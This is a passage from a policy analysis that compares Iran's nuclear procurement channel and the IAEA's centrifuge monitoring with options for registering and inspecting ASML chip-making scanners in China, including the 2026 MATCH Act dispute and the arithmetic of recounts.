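| January 2016 to June 2017 | 16 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Half-year to mid-2018 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Following half-year | 5, plus 3 carried over | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The rows cannot be added to get a total, because the second half of 2017 is missing and a proposal under review in one period could appear again in the next. In the periods covered, the working group rarely refused a sale formally. Governments withdrew more proposals than the group turned down, perhaps because they preferred to withdraw when they expected an objection.

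The fall from 13 proposals to five came just after the United States left the deal in May 2018 and began to restore its sanctions, which also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran. The withdrawal and sanctions probably explain much of the drop, though the numbers are small. The Security Council received no new proposals between late June and December 2022 (UN Security Council, 2022) or in the second half of 2023 (UN Security Council, 2023). It received eight notifications of work that needed no approval in the 2022 period and three in the 2023 period. Frazier (2023), the Council's facilitator for the resolution, noted in *Sixteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* that the Joint Commission did not meet in the second half of 2023.

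A low count can mean that Iran needed little from abroad or that it was buying outside the channel, and the channel's own records don't show which.

### The aluminium case of 2019

On 18 July 2019 the United States sanctioned seven companies and five people in Iran, China and Belgium. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Iranian Nuclear Enrichment Network*, they had been buying materials for Iran's Centrifuge Technology Company (TESA), which makes centrifuges for the country's atomic energy organisation and had been under American sanctions since 2011.

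The trade site Middle East Metals' *US Treasury sanctions a network of companies procuring aluminum products* reports that an Iranian company, Bakhtar Raad Sepahan, worked with its office in Belgium to buy Chinese aluminium products, which went directly from China to Iran. One of the Chinese sellers, Henan Jiayuan Aluminum Industry, supplied goods worth more than half a million dollars. The law firm Orrick's summary, *OFAC sanctions international network involved in procuring materials for Iranian nuclear program* (2019), adds that the materials were on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, so the nuclear deal required approval for them.

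Half a million dollars, a small sum in the aluminium trade, would buy 50 tonnes of the metal at $10 a kilogram. The four rotor tubes of an IR-1 weigh about 1.5 kilograms in total if their walls are 1 millimetre thick. Even if nine-tenths of the metal went into casings and scrap, the rest would make tubes for more than 3,000 centrifuges.

The accusation came from the United States, which had left the deal and wanted to increase pressure on Iran. In *US Designates New Iran Centrifuge Material Supply Networks*, a King's College London study, Peel (2019) treats the claims as unproven but says company registration data suggest the transfers took place after the parties had adopted the deal. He says this would be a serious violation, because Iran could lawfully buy such goods only through the procurement channel.

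That made the accusation easier to judge, because nobody had to prove that the aluminium ended up in a rotor, only that Iran had bought listed goods without approval. Under the fourth annex, Iran had promised not to acquire such goods for nuclear activities that broke the deal, and the participants had promised to sell them only with approval. Any participant could take a suspicious purchase to the Joint Commission. The United States had given up its place there 14 months earlier, so it used its own sanctions law. It could freeze the companies' assets that way, but it could not bring the aluminium back or send anyone to look for it.

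The buyer's identity also mattered. The law firm Willkie's note *OFAC designates Iranian missile procurement networks* (2019) reports that in August 2019 the United States sanctioned another Iranian network for buying aluminium alloy, this time for the defence ministry. An exporter could not tell from a crate of aluminium whether it was for a centrifuge, a missile or a civilian factory. A scanner has only one use, and an immersion model costs tens of millions of dollars, so a secret sale would be much harder to disguise as ordinary trade.

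### Export licences for scanners

China has no agreement with the exporting countries that resembles the procurement channel. The sellers' governments decide what their companies may ship. The Dutch government makes the main decision for ASML, but the United States has repeatedly influenced it.

The Netherlands has barred sales of EUV scanners to China since 2019, when it let the licence for SMIC's machine lapse. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X that opposes further American legislation, describes the American pressure behind that decision. The United States could block a foreign-made machine only if enough of its value came from American parts, and the scanner bound for China fell below that threshold. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. American officials also showed the Dutch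 an intelligence assessment.

In 2023 the Netherlands extended its controls to the most advanced DUV machines. The United States meanwhile required licences for two older ASML immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In September 2024 the Dutch updated their rules to cover both, and ASML told shareholders that it would now apply to the Dutch government for those licences. The United States has since extended its foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to goods made abroad with American technology, to chip-making equipment. By June 2026, according to Techzine, it was also pressing the Dutch not to renew licences for DUV machines going to China.

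These controls came in stages, and Chinese companies bought more equipment in the time between them. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that Chinese companies accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024. By one estimate it cites, the number of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023. Iran had no similar gap between controls, because the procurement channel replaced older UN bans on the day the deal took effect.

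A licence also gives the exporting government less information after delivery than Iran's procurement channel provided. Under EU rules, the buyer normally has to sign a statement of the end use, much as Iran's authorities did. But this does not give officials access to the factory, and it is unclear whether Dutch officials have ever inspected an installed scanner in China. American export-control officers visit some Chinese buyers of licensed goods, but only if the Chinese commerce ministry agrees. Since October 2022 the United States has threatened to restrict companies whose government delays such a visit for 60 days.

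### Servicing as a lever

Exporters have another source of influence, because owners of ASML's scanners depend on the company's engineers and spare parts. Nobody had this influence over Iran, whose technicians maintained their own centrifuges.

If ASML stopped servicing a scanner, the machine would keep working until something failed that the owner could not repair. Many owners would then strip one broken machine to repair others. Suppose a fraction f of the machines develops such a fault each year, and the sound parts of one stripped machine can repair k others. The share still working after n years is then

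(1 − f / (k + 1))ⁿ.

If 15 per cent of scanners fail each year and none are stripped for parts, 61 out of 100 still work after three years. If parts from each stripped scanner can repair four others, 91 still work. The real figures could be quite different, since the same module might fail in every scanner, and stripping would not help then. But a ban on servicing probably does less damage in its first years than its supporters expect.

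It would also end the visits that keep ASML's list of locations up to date, just as owners began taking machines apart and moving numbered modules between frames. @lithos_graphein told Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to the Chinese scanner maker Shanghai Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the scanners apart and extract their data.

Servicing is more useful as a threat or a condition. ASML could agree to repair a machine only if its engineer may first record the machine's location in the factory and the serial numbers of its main modules. The owner would get a working scanner, and the exporting government would learn more than it does from a signed statement. Owners may object that this turns repair staff into inspectors, and the Chinese government could forbid them to hand over the information. Still, ASML's engineers already go inside these factories,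 and most of the information they would record is already on the machines.

### The MATCH Act and the Dutch objections

The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would press allied governments to block most of the sales that the Dutch still license. As Amuse on X describes the two versions, the Senate's covers every immersion DUV scanner and singles out factories linked to Huawei, SMIC and the large Chinese memory makers. It gives the US government 150 days to act and allows one delay of up to 90 days. The House version, which the Foreign Affairs Committee passed by 36 votes to 8, allows 240 days and bars the government from using its waiver to accept allied rules that are weaker in practice. If an ally has not adopted equivalent controls by the deadline, the United States would impose them on the ally's companies.

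The delay would give buyers another chance to stockpile. China could buy nearly 60 more NXT:1980i scanners in 240 days at the rate estimated for 2025, about 89 a year, if the Dutch kept granting licences.

By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved adding it to the annual defence bill, the last approval congressional leaders needed. Both chambers still had to vote on the package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The text had changed little, with one concession to equipment makers that would let them service restricted machines in China with American permission instead of banning them from doing so.

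The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American territory. In November its foreign ministry called this reach "unacceptable" and said it preferred to decide on licences case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government made the same point to Politico, describing it as a matter of how partners should treat each other. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports his warning that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December,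 and the European Union had also objected.

The bill's supporters point to the machines China has bought since 2022, some of which SMIC uses to make AI processors. Its critics reply that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand that production without new DUV scanners. Hindustan Times adds that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead. Chinese suppliers' share of China's chip-equipment purchases has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026.

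The same defence package would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to carry a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism. Eastland mentions no similar requirement for scanners, which are fewer and much easier to find.

### An agreed channel or a licence imposed from outside

The main advantage of an agreed channel is that the buyer makes promises too. If a Chinese company obtained a restricted scanner through a dealer in a third country, the dealer might break Dutch or American law, but the company would break no commitment made by its own government. Iran had agreed to get listed goods only with approval and to let inspectors or the exporting state visit the place where it used them, so refusing a visit would have been a breach. Iran accepted the visits because the channel let it buy goods that sanctions would otherwise have kept out.

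That reason holds only if the lawful route is worth using. If one working-group member could stop any sale, or if American sanctions deterred sellers, Iran gained little by applying. If the accusation in the aluminium case is true, Iran bought outside the channel while it was still open. A similar channel for scanners could fail in the same way if China applied for 50 machines a year and a single government kept objecting. To prevent this, the channel would need a rule that sales of certain models to declared factories go ahead unless several members object.

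Export licences are a simpler way to limit China's scanner imports than a procurement channel like Iran's. Very few companies sell scanners, so a handful of governments can stop exports without the buyer's consent. No EUV machines are permitted in China, and ASML can check this against its own delivery list, although American officials suspect that a machine reached China. Licensing depends on agreement among the sellers' governments, and the dispute over the MATCH Act is about whether the United States can do without that agreement. Export rules also cannot stop China from making its own scanners.

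Several hundred immersion scanners are already in China, and refusing to sell more does not reveal where they are. An agreed procurement channel would therefore help most with these machines. The Netherlands could license further sales and servicing of older models in return for a list of every immersion scanner in China and the right to visit each one. China would get a legal supply for factories that make ordinary chips, but it would have to disclose where its existing scanners are, including those in factories that make AI processors. It might well decide that the new scanners are not worth the disclosure.

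## How Iran's centrifuge record was lost, and whether a scanner record could be rebuilt

Iran let inspectors monitor its rotor workshops for five years and then stopped. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior Iranian nuclear scientist, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring the government to end the extra inspections unless other countries eased their sanctions within about two months. On 15 February 2021 Iran told the IAEA that it would end the extra inspections on 23 February.

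### The recordings that Iran kept

Rafael Grossi flew to Tehran and on 21 February announced a compromise. The IAEA's cameras would keep running for up to three months, but Iran would hold the recordings. Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions in that time, and erase them if not. Inspectors could not see the recordings for the moment, but if Iran handed them over, they could work out how many tubes and bellows it had made.

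The two sides extended the arrangement once, to 24 June 2021. The day before it ran out, saboteurs damaged the workshop at Karaj where Iran made rotor tubes and bellows. The attack destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras and badly damaged another, and Iran took all four down. When inspectors examined the remains in September, the storage unit of the destroyed camera was missing. Iran said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras. The IAEA rejected the idea, and Grossi called it absurd.

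On 12 September Iran agreed to let inspectors service their equipment at sites other than the Karaj workshop and change the memory cards, which stayed in Iran under joint seals. It did not accept new cameras at Karaj until 15 December. The Wall Street Journal reported in November, citing diplomats, that the workshop had restarted in late August and had since made parts for at least 170 advanced centrifuges. If so, no IAEA camera recorded that production, and even a full handover of the recordings would have left it out.

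On 8 June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Over the next few days Iran removed 27 cameras and other devices that the agency had installed under the deal, which ended the remaining recording. The IAEA reported that it had therefore lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, "which it will not be possible to restore". Iran still held the earlier recordings, but even handing them all over could not have given inspectors an unbroken record, because the cameras were no longer running. Inspectors put cameras back in the Isfahan workshops in May 2023, but Iran kept those recordings too, and the new recordings could not show what the workshops had made in the previous eleven months.

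### What inspectors could still see

Iran's safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty remained in force, and it covered the enrichment plants because they contained uranium. Inspectors therefore kept counting the centrifuges there for more than four years after they lost the workshops. In September 2025 the IAEA listed when it had last verified each part of the programme:

| What the IAEA monitored | Last verified |
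|---|---|
| Enrichment at the Natanz pilot plant | 11 June 2025 |
| Enrichment at Fordow | 10 June 2025 |
| Enrichment at the main Natanz plant | 27 May 2025 |
| Uranium stocks | 17 May 2025 |
| Electronic monitors that measure enrichment continuously | June 2022 |
| Manufacture of centrifuges, rotor tubes and bellows | February 2021 |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 |

Inspectors could count the centrifuges installed in the enrichment halls, which gave them a minimum for the number Iran had made. They could not see spare rotors, machines in workshops, or anything Iran might have sent to an undeclared site.

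The last row matters because the uranium accounts were the second check on the count of equipment. Iran converts ore concentrate into the gas for its centrifuges, and ordinary safeguards follow uranium closely only from a later stage of processing. After February 2021, Iran could have sent some concentrate to a secret conversion plant without its accounts showing a shortage. It would have needed to hide that plant as well as the centrifuges, so the uranium check still made cheating harder. But Iran weakened this check and ended the monitoring of rotors on the same day, by the same decision.

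### From the strikes of June 2025 to the end of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran told the agency that it planned to set up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to examine it on 13 June but cancelled the visit when Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and they ended on 24 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

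The agency thus lost count of Iran's installed centrifuges and its uranium at the same time. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. Iran has not told the agency how much of this survived.

An agreement in Cairo on 9 September 2025 briefly let inspectors back into some places. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), they had visited seven of the 13 facilities that escaped the strikes by 20 November, when the board passed another resolution and Iran ended the agreement. By late February 2026 inspectors had been to every unaffected facility except a power station in early construction, but to none of the bombed ones. The IAEA could give no information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges or on whether Iran was still making them.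 The report is dated 27 February, the day before a new war with the United States and Israel began.

That war brought more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported. Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, its first such referral in 20 years. Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any Council action.

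In a confidential report on 13 November, the IAEA told its members it was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let inspectors into the Isfahan plant or shown them the design, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Seventeen months after Iran had declared the plant, the agency still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained uranium. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr nuclear power station.

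Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). That is somewhat reassuring about the enrichment plants, which satellites can photograph, but less so about rotors, which workers can make in an ordinary workshop.

### The reasons each side gives

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the board in September that the damage made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reported that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wants a procedure for wartime inspections approved before Iran allows access. Kazem Gharibabadi,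 a deputy foreign minister, went further in November, saying that inspectors would have to wait until the war was over for good and Iran had got what it wanted from the United States, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

Iran also accuses the agency of taking sides. When Iran suspended cooperation in 2025, it cited the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), and Eslami repeated the point on 29 November 2026. China and Russia support Iran on this. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reports a joint statement in which the three countries asked for assurances, before inspections fully resumed, that nobody would attack or threaten the sites again.

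The IAEA answers that the safeguards agreement remains binding. Grossi wrote to Iran on 3 February 2026 that its cooperation could not depend on the removal of what it saw as threats. According to the four Western governments on the board that press Iran hardest, he has also said repeatedly that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors from the bombed sites. On the first day of the 2025 attacks, he reminded the board of resolutions that call armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of the UN Charter, but Iran wanted him to condemn Israel and the United States.

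Iran's safety argument is plausible for collapsed halls and for tunnels that might be bombed again. It does not explain why Iran has not sent the IAEA a written account of what survived, since the IAEA could receive one without sending inspectors into the tunnels. Iran may fear that an attacker would use such an account to choose targets. That fear is harder to dismiss, and a scanner owner asked for a similar list might share it.

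### Why a new count cannot close the gap

If Iran admitted inspectors and showed them 5,000 centrifuges, they could number every rotor tube and bellows and start a new inventory. But they could count only the centrifuges they were shown, so they would not know whether Iran had 5,000 or 8,000. Inspectors could have used the old inventory to detect a gap of 3,000, but it ends in February 2021.

Inspectors can estimate how many machines they might be missing. If S₀ is the stock at the last good count, r the rate of production, g the length of the gap and V the number that inspectors can see, then the unseen stock is at most

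H = S₀ + r × g − V.

The time from 23 February 2021 to the first strikes on 13 June 2025 was about 52 months. Iran Watch's figures give about 14,600 installed centrifuges of the advanced types at the end of it. Suppose Iran already had 2,000 of these in early 2021, including about 1,000 IR-2m machines from before the deal. It must then have made at least 12,600 during the gap, or about 240 a month. The size of the unseen stock depends on how much faster than that Iran could work:

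| Basis for the production rate | Centrifuges a month | Made in 52 months | Largest unseen stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' account of Karaj in autumn 2021 | 70 | 3,600 | None (too few to explain the installed machines) |
| Growth in installed machines | 240 | 12,500 | About none |
| A quarter more than that | 300 | 15,600 | 3,000 |
| Iran's claim for a new rotor factory | 1,500 | 78,000 | 65,400 |

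The last row uses a July 2018 claim by Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, that a new factory could make rotors for up to 60 centrifuges a day, or 1,500 a month at 25 working days. This was probably either a boast or a peak rate that the factory could not sustain. Making 65,400 extra centrifuges would have taken about 44 tonnes of carbon fibre, at two tubes per machine and a third of a kilogram of fibre per tube. Iran would have struggled to buy or make that much unnoticed.

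The diplomats' figure, by contrast, is too low. It described a workshop that was just restarting, and Iran went on to install more than three times as many new machines as that rate would have allowed. An analyst who treated it as a ceiling in 2021 would have badly underestimated Iran's output by 2025.

The true number is probably nearer the 3,000 of the third row than the 65,400 of the fourth, and it may be close to zero. But a secret plant doesn't need thousands of machines. A cascade of 174 would use only about one in 70 of the centrifuges that Iran made in the gap. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* cites an IAEA yardstick by which the 440.9 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. That last step takes roughly 60 SWU for each weapon. A cascade of 174 IR-6s, running at half the output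 that Iran claims for them, would complete it for one weapon in less than a month.

The strikes then made V uncertain as well. Grossi told the BBC on 16 June 2025 that the sudden loss of power had probably wrecked the centrifuges at Natanz. If Iran salvaged 5 per cent of its installed machines, it has about 1,100. Inspectors who reach the halls will find broken rotors and have trouble telling the fragments of 50 tubes from those of 60. The bombs also hit the known workshops, so r may have fallen. If Iran found other premises and worked at half its earlier rate, it could have made another 2,000 centrifuges between the strikes and November 2026.

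Other evidence could narrow the range. Inspectors could ask for purchase records, workshop logs and interviews with staff, and for the recordings from before June 2022 if Iran still has them. They did something similar in South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. With South Africa's cooperation, they went through years of operating records and checked them against the enriched uranium that remained. They would have no similar way to check rotor records. The IAEA reported in September 2022 that any new baseline for centrifuges would take a long time to establish and would remain uncertain, and that the uncertainty would grow the longer the gap in monitoring lasted.

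### How far a recount could restore a scanner record

The same sum gives a much better answer for a country that buys all its scanners abroad, because r is zero and inspectors can check the sellers' lists.

Suppose China had agreed to a register of the 343 immersion scanners that the Center for Technology & Statecraft thinks it imported, all still in existence. China then shuts inspectors out for nearly five years and nine months, as long as Iran has kept them from its rotor workshops, and nobody sells it any more scanners. When the inspectors return, they find 310. At most 33 scanners are missing, and ASML's list shows which ones. If China can show inspectors 20 sets of broken optics with the right serial numbers, at most 13 scanners can be running somewhere else, a limit that inspectors can calculate without guessing a production rate. If a team could check three machines a day, the recount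 would take about five months, and the owners could hardly move a scanner from one factory to another ahead of the team.

The recount would not restore the full record, because inspectors could not tell where a scanner had been in the meantime or who had used it. A factory could also have upgraded an old machine with new stages or software, and the maker's service log would not show the upgrade if the maker's engineers had stopped visiting.

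A state might also put the nameplate of a scrapped ASML scanner on one of its own machines. The count would still match, but one of the machines would be undeclared. Inspectors could detect this by comparing the small errors in the optics, which differ from one set to the next, with the maker's measurements from before delivery. Engineers can correct some of the errors by adjusting the lenses, so ASML and Zeiss would have to say which ones last.

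Stripping machines for parts is less of a problem than it seems, provided the register tracks the optics. If China moved the optics from those 33 missing machines into Chinese frames, it would have 33 working scanners that look new, but no more than the 33 already counted as missing. Only someone who can make projection optics could exceed that number.

China is learning to make its own immersion scanners, which would give inspectors the same problem they have in Iran. If Chinese makers met their plans for 2026 and 2027 and then kept output at about 20 scanners a year, a monitoring gap as long as Iran's that began in January 2026 would leave about 100 machines uncounted, equal to nearly a third of the imported stock. If output doubled every year after 2027, the gap would leave more than 500 uncounted. Inspectors would have to estimate the production rate, and they could be as far off as the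 2021 estimate for Karaj. Until China also made its own special glass, records of foreign suppliers' glass sales might give inspectors an upper limit on the number of scanners, as carbon fibre does for rotors.

### When the remote connection drops

ASML says it detects any loss of connection to its EUV machines. Inspectors keeping a register could use that signal instead of cameras, but a lost connection has many innocent causes, such as maintenance, a power cut or a change to the factory's network. If each of ASML's roughly 340 EUV scanners lost its connection once a year for such a reason, inspectors would receive almost one alarm a day.

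Inspectors would have time to investigate when a scanner stops reporting, since engineers need weeks to take an EUV scanner apart. A rule could give the owner a week to explain and require it to admit an inspector within three weeks. An engineer already in the factory could settle most cases by checking the scanner's nameplate and the serial numbers on its optics.

The rule fails if every machine in a country stops reporting at once. That could happen if Washington or The Hague ordered ASML to stop its services, or if Beijing ordered factories to disconnect foreign equipment for security reasons. Inspectors would then have several hundred alarms to investigate and no permission to visit. Remote monitoring is cheap in ordinary times, but in a crisis it would probably fail for the same reasons that visits would.

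A connection also proves less than a seal, because it shows only that something with the right credentials is responding. The owner controls the building and the network, and with enough effort could keep a signal running after the scanner was gone. Inspectors would still need to visit, perhaps once a year, to confirm that the machine responding is the one on the list.

### When a state withdraws its consent

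Iran cut back its cooperation in response to outside pressure. Parliament passed its law after the killing of Fakhrizadeh, the cameras came down just after the IAEA's board passed a resolution, and the Cairo agreement ended on the day the board passed another. Monitoring gave Iran something to withhold when it had few other ways to respond. China could likewise suspend visits to its chip factories if the United States tightened export controls.

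The monitoring of Iran's centrifuge rotors rested on a political deal, and Iran dropped it with eight days' notice. The counting in the enrichment halls lasted four years longer because it rested on a treaty. Bombing then interrupted it, and Iran suspended it under a law that the IAEA says Iran had no right to apply. No treaty covers silicon wafers, so if a scanner agreement ended, every inspection would end too.

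Negotiators could soften this by requiring a longer notice period, such as the three months a state must give before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a full count during it, so that the register would end with a fresh baseline. They could also attach the inspection duty to the machine, as some older IAEA agreements do for a reactor that one country supplied to another. A factory that bought a scanner under the agreement would then have to keep showing it to inspectors for as long as the scanner existed. Neither rule would force a determined state to admit inspectors, but the seller could refuse spare parts to an owner that broke the second rule, which nobody could do to Iran.

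Recordings need safer storage than they had under the 2021 compromise, when Iran held the only copies and could have destroyed them. A scanner agreement could put encrypted copies in a third country and divide the key, so that neither the host country nor the inspectors could open them alone. The host could still withhold its half of the key, but it could not erase the recordings, and a later government might agree to unlock them. Each camera could also send inspectors a short code calculated from the day's pictures. The code would reveal nothing about the pictures, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them before handing them over.

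### Monitoring data and the fear of attack

When Iran came to suspect the cameras at Karaj, its officials already knew that electronics could be used for sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, had made centrifuges at Natanz run at damaging speeds. No public evidence shows that the attackers at Karaj used the IAEA's cameras, which stored their pictures on site and so would have been a poor source of information for anyone outside the workshop.

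Iran has since made the broader charge that Grossi passed sensitive information about its sites to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a commentary sympathetic to Iran. Iran also argues that inspections during a war would help attackers plan the next strikes. Workshops that the IAEA had once monitored were among the targets in June 2025, but that is weak evidence for the charge. The agency had named the enrichment plants in public reports for years, satellites can see the buildings, and Israel's own sources were good enough for it to steal part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018.

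Iran had a military reason to stay silent even if every inspector was trustworthy. After an attack, the most useful thing for the attacker to know is what survived, and an honest declaration to the IAEA would contain that information. The agency shares its reports with the 35 governments on its board, including the United States.

A list of scanners would reveal less about locations, because chip factories are huge and their owners announce them. Knowing which bay each scanner is in would help an attacker more, because a small bomb or a saboteur could wreck a few machines that take months to replace. A register could therefore record only the building and let the inspector find the bay during the visit. It could also leave out which machines were broken or waiting for parts.

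A host would worry more about live data than about the list. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable the EUV machines at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. A Chinese factory would expect the same of any scanner connected to the Netherlands, and would want to disconnect it before a conflict began. Inspectors could accept a monitor that is separate from the scanner and can only send data, or one that the owner reads out once a month. The monthly delay would matter little, since nobody can move a scanner and set it up elsewhere in that time.

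In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them, despite the risk that the lists could be used for targeting. Each government decides what to put on its own list, and neither can inspect the other's sites, so the lists are no model for counting. But the same agreement covers both the lists and the promise not to attack. The Iran deal contained no such promise, and a scanner agreement between rivals would probably need one before either side told the other where its scanners were.

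## What a correct count shows about use and output

If two rivals exchanged full lists of their scanners and inspectors found every machine in its place, the inspectors would know how many scanners each side had, but not how many wafers the machines had printed or what was on them. In Iran, inspectors could answer the equivalent questions because they also measured the uranium.

### Two counts in Iran

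The deal required counts of both centrifuges and enriched uranium. In its May report, the IAEA (2025) still listed both tasks, which were to confirm that stored centrifuges had either stayed in storage or replaced broken ones, and to measure the low-enriched uranium inside the enrichment plants.

To make a weapon in secret, Iran would have needed hidden centrifuges and hidden uranium. The IAEA's yardstick for one weapon is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent. The natural uranium that a plant must feed in is

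F = P (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W),

where P is the weight of the product and x_P, x_F and x_W are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the natural uranium and the waste. The operator chooses the waste share. An operator with plenty of uranium can throw away more of the uranium-235 and manage with fewer centrifuges:

| Uranium-235 left in the waste | Natural uranium for one weapon | Separative work | IR-1 centrifuges needed to finish in a year |
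|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 4.9 tonnes | 6,300 SWU | 7,900 |
| 0.3 per cent | 6.1 tonnes | 5,400 SWU | 6,700 |
| 0.4 per cent | 8.0 tonnes | 4,700 SWU | 5,900 |

Iran Watch estimates that about 3,000 centrifuges would fit in 32,000 square feet, roughly the size of the secret plant in its older estimate. If such a plant held IR-2m machines and took four months per weapon, each weapon would need 4,000 to 5,000 SWU, close to the figure in the last row.

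The centrifuge count and the uranium count each limited what Iran could gain by evading the other. If Iran had hidden 6,700 centrifuges but no uranium, it would have had to take about six tonnes of uranium from its declared stocks, far more than measurement error could explain. If it had hidden the uranium but no centrifuges, it would have had to enrich it at the declared plants, which inspectors could enter every day.

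Inspectors could also check the machine count against the amount of uranium produced. The 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz could deliver about 4,050 SWU a year, enough for roughly 870 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, the highest level the deal allowed. If the plant had produced 1,100 kilograms in a year, inspectors would have looked for extra or better machines, and if it had produced 600, they would have asked whether some machines had stood idle or been removed.

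### Uranium that nobody declared

Both counts would fail if Iran had its own undeclared uranium. It might mine the ore in secret or divert concentrate, and either way it would then need a secret conversion plant. The weight is not much of an obstacle, because six tonnes of natural uranium makes about nine tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, which fits in one industrial shipping cylinder about four metres long.

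Iran has hidden uranium before, on a smaller scale. In 1991 it imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds from China, less than a third of what one weapon needs, without telling the IAEA. The agency learned of the import in 2003, and inspectors found that 1.9 kilograms of the imported uranium hexafluoride was missing. Iran blamed leaking valves, then admitted that its engineers had used the gas to test centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. The missing uranium, together with particles that inspectors found in the building, helped expose undeclared centrifuges.

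In another case, which is still open, inspectors took samples at undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020 and concluded that Iran might have moved nuclear material and equipment to an unknown place in late 2003 and early 2004. According to Rauf, these included small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride that may have been full. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) note in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the agency has been investigating Iran's undeclared material and activities for more than two decades. Inspectors can find traces of uranium 15 years later, but they cannot tell from the traces where the rest is now.

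### What one missed centrifuge is worth

One IR-1 working alone would need about 6,700 years to enrich enough natural uranium for a weapon. An IR-2m would need about 1,200 years, and an IR-6 more than 500 at the output Iran claims. A small error in the count therefore matters little. If inspectors missed 51 centrifuges at Natanz, or 1 per cent of the total there, those machines would need about 130 years to do the same.

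That holds only while inspectors also know where the enriched uranium is. Starting from uranium at 60 per cent, enriching enough for a weapon takes roughly 60 SWU, which the same 51 machines could do in about a year and a half. Iran's stock of 60 per cent uranium made each missed centrifuge about 90 times more useful. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran made 10 per cent more centrifuges than it installed between February 2021 and May 2025, it would have more than 1,300 unused advanced machines. At 4 to 5 SWU a year each, they could enrich enough natural uranium for a weapon in about a year.

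### What one missed scanner is worth

The yearly output of a scanner is

wafers a year = exposures an hour × 8,760 × share of time running / exposures per wafer,

where an exposure is one pass of a whole wafer through the machine and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the NXE:3800E handles 220 wafers an hour. The industry site SemiWiki reported in 2022 that the model before it was available about 93 per cent of the time. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, prints up to 25 layers with EUV in its first 3-nanometre process, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*. Together these figures give

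220 × 8,760 × 0.93 / 25 ≈ 72,000

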